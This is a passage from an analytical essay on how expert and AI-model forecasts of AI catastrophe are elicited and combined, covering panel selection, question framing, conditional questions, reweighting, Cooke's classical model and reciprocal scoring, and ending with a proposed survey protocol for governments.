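In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had already arrived. They also cited powers that would take effect under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

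The export-control order came two days after the survey closed. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, which fits the second group's argument. The delay to GPT-5.6 looks much closer to what the question described, but whether it counts depends on the government's reasons and how far the government compelled OpenAI.

If the delay counts as a restriction, the panel badly misjudged the timing. If the risk of a restriction were constant, a 25% chance by 2028 would imply only about a 2% chance in the first seven weeks, when the delay happened. But one surprise can't show that the panel habitually underestimates governments. Nor would it show that technical training caused the error, since superforecasters, whose speciality is closer to politics, gave the same probability for 2030.

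In the same survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Those who feared more such reversals argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. These forecasts draw on political science at least as much as on computer science, and the reversals would affect which policies are possible later.

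### What AI researchers want, and the missing comparison

Support for a slowdown among AI researchers seems to have grown. Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which about 40% opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% favoured it. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, and a researcher could oppose maximum speed without wanting to go slower than today, so the two results don't show how much opinion has changed.

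A narrow majority also depends on who replies. Suppose 55% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping. If researchers with that view were just over 1.2 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would be a minority of the researchers contacted. If they were about 1.8 times as likely to respond, their true share would be 40%. Response rates often differ by a factor of about 1.2 in surveys of researchers, so the result is better evidence of widespread support than of majority support.

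Neither survey result shows whether researchers think a slowdown is achievable. A computer scientist may want one but consider it hopeless, or an economist may think it achievable but too costly. No published study appears to compare how policy staff, economists and computer scientists judge its feasibility. LEAP asked all three groups the same question about government restrictions, but the Institute's summary gives a single median for the experts. CFR and IST surveyed people with foreign policy or government experience, but asked different questions.

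A comparison of this kind could show whether political judgement explains high estimates of catastrophe. It would if computer scientists thought government action much less likely than policy staff did, but the two groups agreed about the danger once told which policies to assume. If they still disagreed under the same assumptions, something else would explain the difference. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China, and predicts many contradictory answers at first. Its questions would cover what the risks are and how best to reduce them, but not whether either government would agree to act.

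## Panels, questions and weights that reduce the effect of shared background

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of probability judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Organisers choose a panel, write the questions and combine the answers, and the experts' shared background can distort the result at each stage. Some of these distortions are easy to correct, but others can't be corrected because the organisers can't observe them or have no outcomes to check the answers against.

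### Choosing the panel

Organisers can stop one group from dominating a panel by setting quotas, such as 50 AI researchers, 50 economists and 50 policy analysts, with a third of each group from outside North America and Europe. Quotas change a panel's forecast only if the groups disagree. The professions in LEAP gave similar forecasts of AI progress, so a different mix would have changed the results very little. The share of AI risk specialists can matter far more. If specialists put the probability of catastrophe at 30% on average and everyone else put it at 5%, raising the specialists' share of the panel from 10% to 40% would double the average from 7.5% to 15%.

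The right share for each group depends on who counts as an expert on an event that has never happened, so no formula gives it. But organisers can report each group's answers separately and publish their selection criteria, so readers can see who was left out.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts that was led partly from MIT, published its selection criteria. People qualified if they had two years' experience in a relevant job, such as AI policy work in government, or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three qualified through experience, and 228 met both criteria. An economist who thought the risks too small to study would usually have met neither criterion.

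Criteria also can't control who comes forward. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on other participants' recommendations, and 163 took part. The other 109 panellists evidently came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, which may favour unusually worried people. Two panellists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, but two people could hardly change the overall results.

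The panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* came from 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 experts who gave their region were in North America or Europe. Another 17 were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. The panel was more varied by occupation. It included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, national policymakers and risk managers from financial firms. Only nine panellists said they worked for a company building the most advanced AI.

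The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still drift towards the group's average, as the students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment did. Anonymity also can't reveal a mistake that everyone picked up from the same reading. In the later rounds, each person's earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged people from reconsidering them.

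### Why the Delphi study's probabilities are so high

The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took new measures against AI risks. They gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even if people took "pragmatic" measures. The table shows four of the risks they rated most severe.

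| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35%. The Delphi panel gave probabilities many times higher, but for a much broader range of outcomes. Its scale counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, left several countries without power or created a total surveillance state, among other possibilities. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

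The severity of the event explains most of the difference between two estimates from LEAP's own experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is roughly 50 times the 0.3% they gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and not far below the Delphi panel's highest figures. The comparison is rough because medians don't multiply exactly, 50 deaths is a far lower bar than a million, and the Delphi scale included harms that LEAP's question didn't.

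The Delphi panel's figures are also means, while LEAP's are medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the same answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The Delphi scale's thresholds weren't equivalent to one another either. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as equal in severity to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, the scale's $100 billion threshold equals about 45,000 deaths, while its threshold of a million deaths equals $2.2 trillion. An expert who thought mainly about money was therefore judging a much more likely event than one who thought about lives. If economists tend to think about money and biosecurity experts about lives, their backgrounds would make their estimates differ even if they agreed completely about AI.

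Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew well, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. People may worry most about the danger they have chosen to study. All the experts also picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in that vote but 20th in severity, as rated by its specialists. Those specialists were apparently less alarmed than their colleagues, although the two questions differed.

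Readers can't combine the 18 probabilities into one, because one cyberattack could cause several of the outcomes together and the organisers didn't ask for a combined estimate. If each probability were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophic outcome by 2030.

### Percentages and odds

The format of a question can change the answers even when the event stays the same. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed college graduates, who, according to Williams, came mostly from the UK and the US. The 912 respondents gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100.

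In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute showed people from this sample ten examples of odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

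The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples. People usually see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so the "1 in X" format may itself suggest tiny numbers. The examples may also have suggested tiny numbers. Organisers could separate these effects by randomly dividing people into four groups, with each group answering in either percentages or odds after seeing either mostly common or mostly rare events.

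It isn't obvious whether 2% or 1 in 30 million better reflects what the graduates believed. The lower figure would make extinction from AI this century a hundred times less likely than one particular person dying by lightning. Few people who had thought about AI risk would defend an estimate that low. But 2% may only have been the smallest percentage that felt natural to people who considered extinction very unlikely.

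Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI experts or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for them, since most already had views on the subject or were used to working with small probabilities. But even an effect one sixth as strong on a logarithmic scale would change answers by a factor of about nine, slightly more than the eightfold gap between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament's team listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five topics for future research.

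Question format also affects AI researchers' forecasts of progress. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by certain years, and asked the other half in which year that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so background can't explain the difference. Random assignment also lets organisers check whether one profession is more sensitive to format than another, but not which version produces the better forecast.

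### Conditional questions

Organisers can separate beliefs about the pace of AI progress from beliefs about its harm by asking conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company and an economist answer such questions.

| | Engineer | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 60% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if progress is rapid | 5% | 8% |
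| Catastrophe otherwise | 1% | 1% |
| Overall estimate | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Estimate if both gave rapid progress a 40% chance | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The economist expects more harm than the engineer from the same technology, even though the engineer's overall estimate is higher. When both use the same forecast of progress, the economist's estimate is higher. Organisers can apply one forecast to a whole panel, which removes the effect of any group's optimism about progress.

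Conditional forecasts can also stay useful when events move quickly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Once models have those abilities, policymakers can use the higher figure, even if the experts misjudged the timing.

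A difference between two conditional forecasts doesn't necessarily measure cause and effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a weak economy helps them win. LEAP's experts thought catastrophe by 2050 was five times more likely under rapid progress than under slow progress. But rapid progress might also be a sign of weak regulation or an arms race, which would be dangerous for other reasons.

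When a question describes its conditions vaguely, experts can fill in the details from their own backgrounds. The Delphi team described its "pragmatic" scenario only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, because it worried that specific figures would anchor the answers. It acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies. A regulator might have pictured inspections and fines, while an engineer might have pictured better software.

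Organisers also have to decide which conditions to ask about. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk. They rated each question by its value of information for the forecast of extinction from AI by 2100, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question about an event that would raise a forecaster's estimate tenfold scores low if the forecaster gives that event only a 1% chance. Most interviewees were AI experts, so the list may miss political or economic events that other specialists would think important.

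### Reweighting the answers

After a survey closes, organisers can correct for groups that replied unusually often:

weight = group's share of the sampling frame ÷ group's share of the respondents

People tied to effective altruism made up 14% of LEAP's original list but 28% of those who responded. Correcting for this trait alone gives each respondent in this group a weight of 0.14 ÷ 0.28 = 0.5 and every other respondent a weight of 0.86 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.19. If the first group put the probability of catastrophe at 10% on average and the rest put it at 2%, the unweighted average would be 4.2% and the weighted average would be 3.1%. In LEAP itself, reweighting hardly changed the forecasts of AI progress.

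Unequal weights make an average slightly less precise. With these weights, 100 respondents provide about as much precision as 91 equally weighted ones, a small loss that is worth accepting to remove a known imbalance.

Reweighting can't correct for traits the organisers didn't measure. Suppose half of the people with no ties to effective altruism would answer 1% and half 5%, for an average of 3%. If the more worried half are twice as likely to reply, the respondents average 3.7%. Reweighting gives these respondents the same weight, so their average stays at 3.7%. To correct it, the organisers would need to know how worried the non-respondents were.

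Reweighting also cannot repair a narrow sampling frame, because it only makes the respondents resemble the people on the list. Organisers could weight the answers to match a broader group, such as the world's population, but a few people would then count very heavily. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but only two of the 211 Delphi experts who gave a region were there. Each of their answers would have to count about 20 times, so they would determine almost a fifth of the result. If nobody from a region had replied, no weight could represent it. In both cases, the organisers need to recruit more people.

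### Cooke's classical model

Organisers can also give more weight to people who have shown good judgement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known method, the classical model, in 1991.

Experts first answer test questions, such as how many earthquakes a region had last year, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question they give three numbers. They should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers create four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the shares that actually occur, then:

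mismatch = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

The mismatch is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. For a well-calibrated expert who answers N questions, 2N times the mismatch approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The calibration score is the probability, according to that curve, that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid surprises by making their ranges very wide. Then:

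weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight. The table gives an invented example with ten test questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0.044 | 0.311 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Weight before scaling | 0.83 | 0.20 |
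| Share of total weight | 80% | 20% |

Expert B gave narrower ranges, but too many of the true answers fell outside them. If A puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and B puts it at 12%, the weighted average is 4%, compared with 7% if they counted equally. However, their results differ by only two answers out of ten, so luck could easily account for A's advantage.

The model has a fairly good record on other subjects. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33. In an earlier check by Robert Clemen, performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, a margin that chance could explain.

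There are no good test questions for AI catastrophe. Forecasts of harm would be closer to the subject than forecasts of benchmark scores. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. New figures come out every year and the panel has also given ranges, so its forecasts could be scored. But an expert who understands fraud well may have no insight into human extinction.

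Weighting by near-term accuracy probably wouldn't have changed the tournament's risk estimates much, because forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Such weighting can also make a panel less diverse. If one of two experts gets 80% of the weight, the panel is equivalent to only about 1.5 equally weighted people. If the top scorers all learned about AI from the same sources, the weighting would give their shared mistakes more influence.

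### Reciprocal scoring

For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting one another's forecasts. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In theory, if the others are all seeking the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to seek it too.

People who scored well on this gave lower risk estimates. The table uses figures from Hadshar to compare each group's median estimate with the median for its top-scoring fifth.

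| By 2100 | All superforecasters | Top 16 superforecasters | All AI experts | Top five AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Relying on the top scorers would cut the AI experts' estimate of extinction by a factor of more than 12. The lower estimate would depend on five people and assume that those who predict their colleagues' forecasts well also predict the world well. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but no one knows whether they do on long-range ones.

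Reciprocal scoring can reward conformity. Suppose a specialist believes the probability is 10% but expects the group's median to be 1%. The specialist earns most by predicting 1%, whatever the truth. In the tournament, people reported their own forecasts separately, so they had no reason to hide an unusual view, but they also earned nothing for getting it right. If organisers weight people by reciprocal score, they favour those with typical opinions or many friends on the panel. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. These people would score badly even if they were right about AI.

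Asking people to predict the answers of a group they don't know reduces the advantage of having friends on the panel. But if everyone has seen the same headline about a 5% chance of extinction, 5% is a safe prediction for any group, and the scheme may reward people for repeating it.

### AI forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The table compares AIRO's results with the median forecasts of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

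| | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Equally deadly catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Equally deadly catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AI models have no careers or friendships in the field that could sway their answers, and they can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. But they learned about AI risk from human writing, including the essays, surveys and news stories that shaped the human experts. In Kauk's study, models' answers varied far less than AI researchers' did. AIRO's four models also come from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a commercial stake in how people see AI.

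The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), but this spread can't reveal an error they all share. If the correlation between their errors were 0.6, the four would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent forecasters.

The evidence for trusting the models comes mainly from short-range questions, on which the best models now match or beat top human forecasters. Superforecasters' long-range estimates have the same weakness, because they also rest on a short-range record. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the best superforecasters on such questions. In summer 2026, leading AI forecasters also made the same mistake as leading human forecasters, giving only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem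 that year, which it did.

Researchers could test how much models depend on human opinion by training one without any published estimates of AI risk and comparing its forecasts with those of an otherwise identical model. This would be expensive, and the training data would still contain arguments about AI risk. It would be cheaper for organisers to try out a questionnaire on models. They could ask the models thousands of versions of a question, find the wordings that change the answers most, and then test those wordings on people.

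The Institute is also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test whether models can forecast causes and effects. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which nobody can do with history.

### A protocol for one question

Suppose a government wants to know the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050. Its organisers could proceed as follows.

1. Define the event by a number of deaths and a date, and ask about smaller disasters separately. This prevents people from answering different questions, as the Delphi experts may have done.
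2. Draw up separate lists of AI researchers, company staff, AI risk specialists, economists and people who have managed disasters or negotiated treaties, from several regions. Publish the criteria and invite people from each list at random. This keeps one network from choosing the panel.
3. Send an invitation that doesn't mention catastrophe, and pay a random group of non-respondents much more to take part. This reduces non-response bias and measures what remains.
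4. Collect private answers before anyone sees another person's estimate, so that people don't copy a famous colleague or drift towards the average.
5. Ask a random half of each group for percentages and the other half for odds. This measures the effect of the format.
6. Ask for the chance of rapid AI progress, and for the probability of catastrophe with and without it. This separates disagreement about progress from disagreement about harm.
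7. Add near-term questions about AI-related harm and pay for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The results can expose overconfident forecasters and, after enough questions, show whose errors are correlated.
8. Let people exchange anonymous arguments and answer again, and keep both sets of answers. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, and the first set shows whether people then simply moved closer together.
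9. Reweight the answers to match the lists, and publish the results both with and without the weights. This corrects for groups that replied unusually often and shows how much the correction mattered.

Suppose specialists are 30% of the respondents but only 10% of the people on the lists. On average, they give a 60% chance of rapid progress, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it happens and a 2% chance otherwise, so their overall chance of catastrophe is about 6.8%. The other respondents average 30%, 4% and 0.5% on the same questions, or about 1.6% overall. The panel's unweighted average is 3.1%, and reweighting the two groups to match their shares of the lists lowers it to 2.1%.

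If both groups used the reweighted panel's 33% chance of rapid progress, the specialists' estimate would be 4.6% and the others' 1.7%. The gap would shrink from about five percentage points to three, so more than half of the disagreement is about harm. The organisers should therefore spend most of the discussion on how AI could kill so many people, and less on how soon it will improve.

Suppose also that, after reweighting, the half of the panel using percentages averages 3% and the half using odds averages 1.2%. The format then changes the answer by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for reweighting. The organisers should publish the 3% and 1.2% alongside the 2.1% average, since a government that saw only the average would think the panel's answer more precise than it is.
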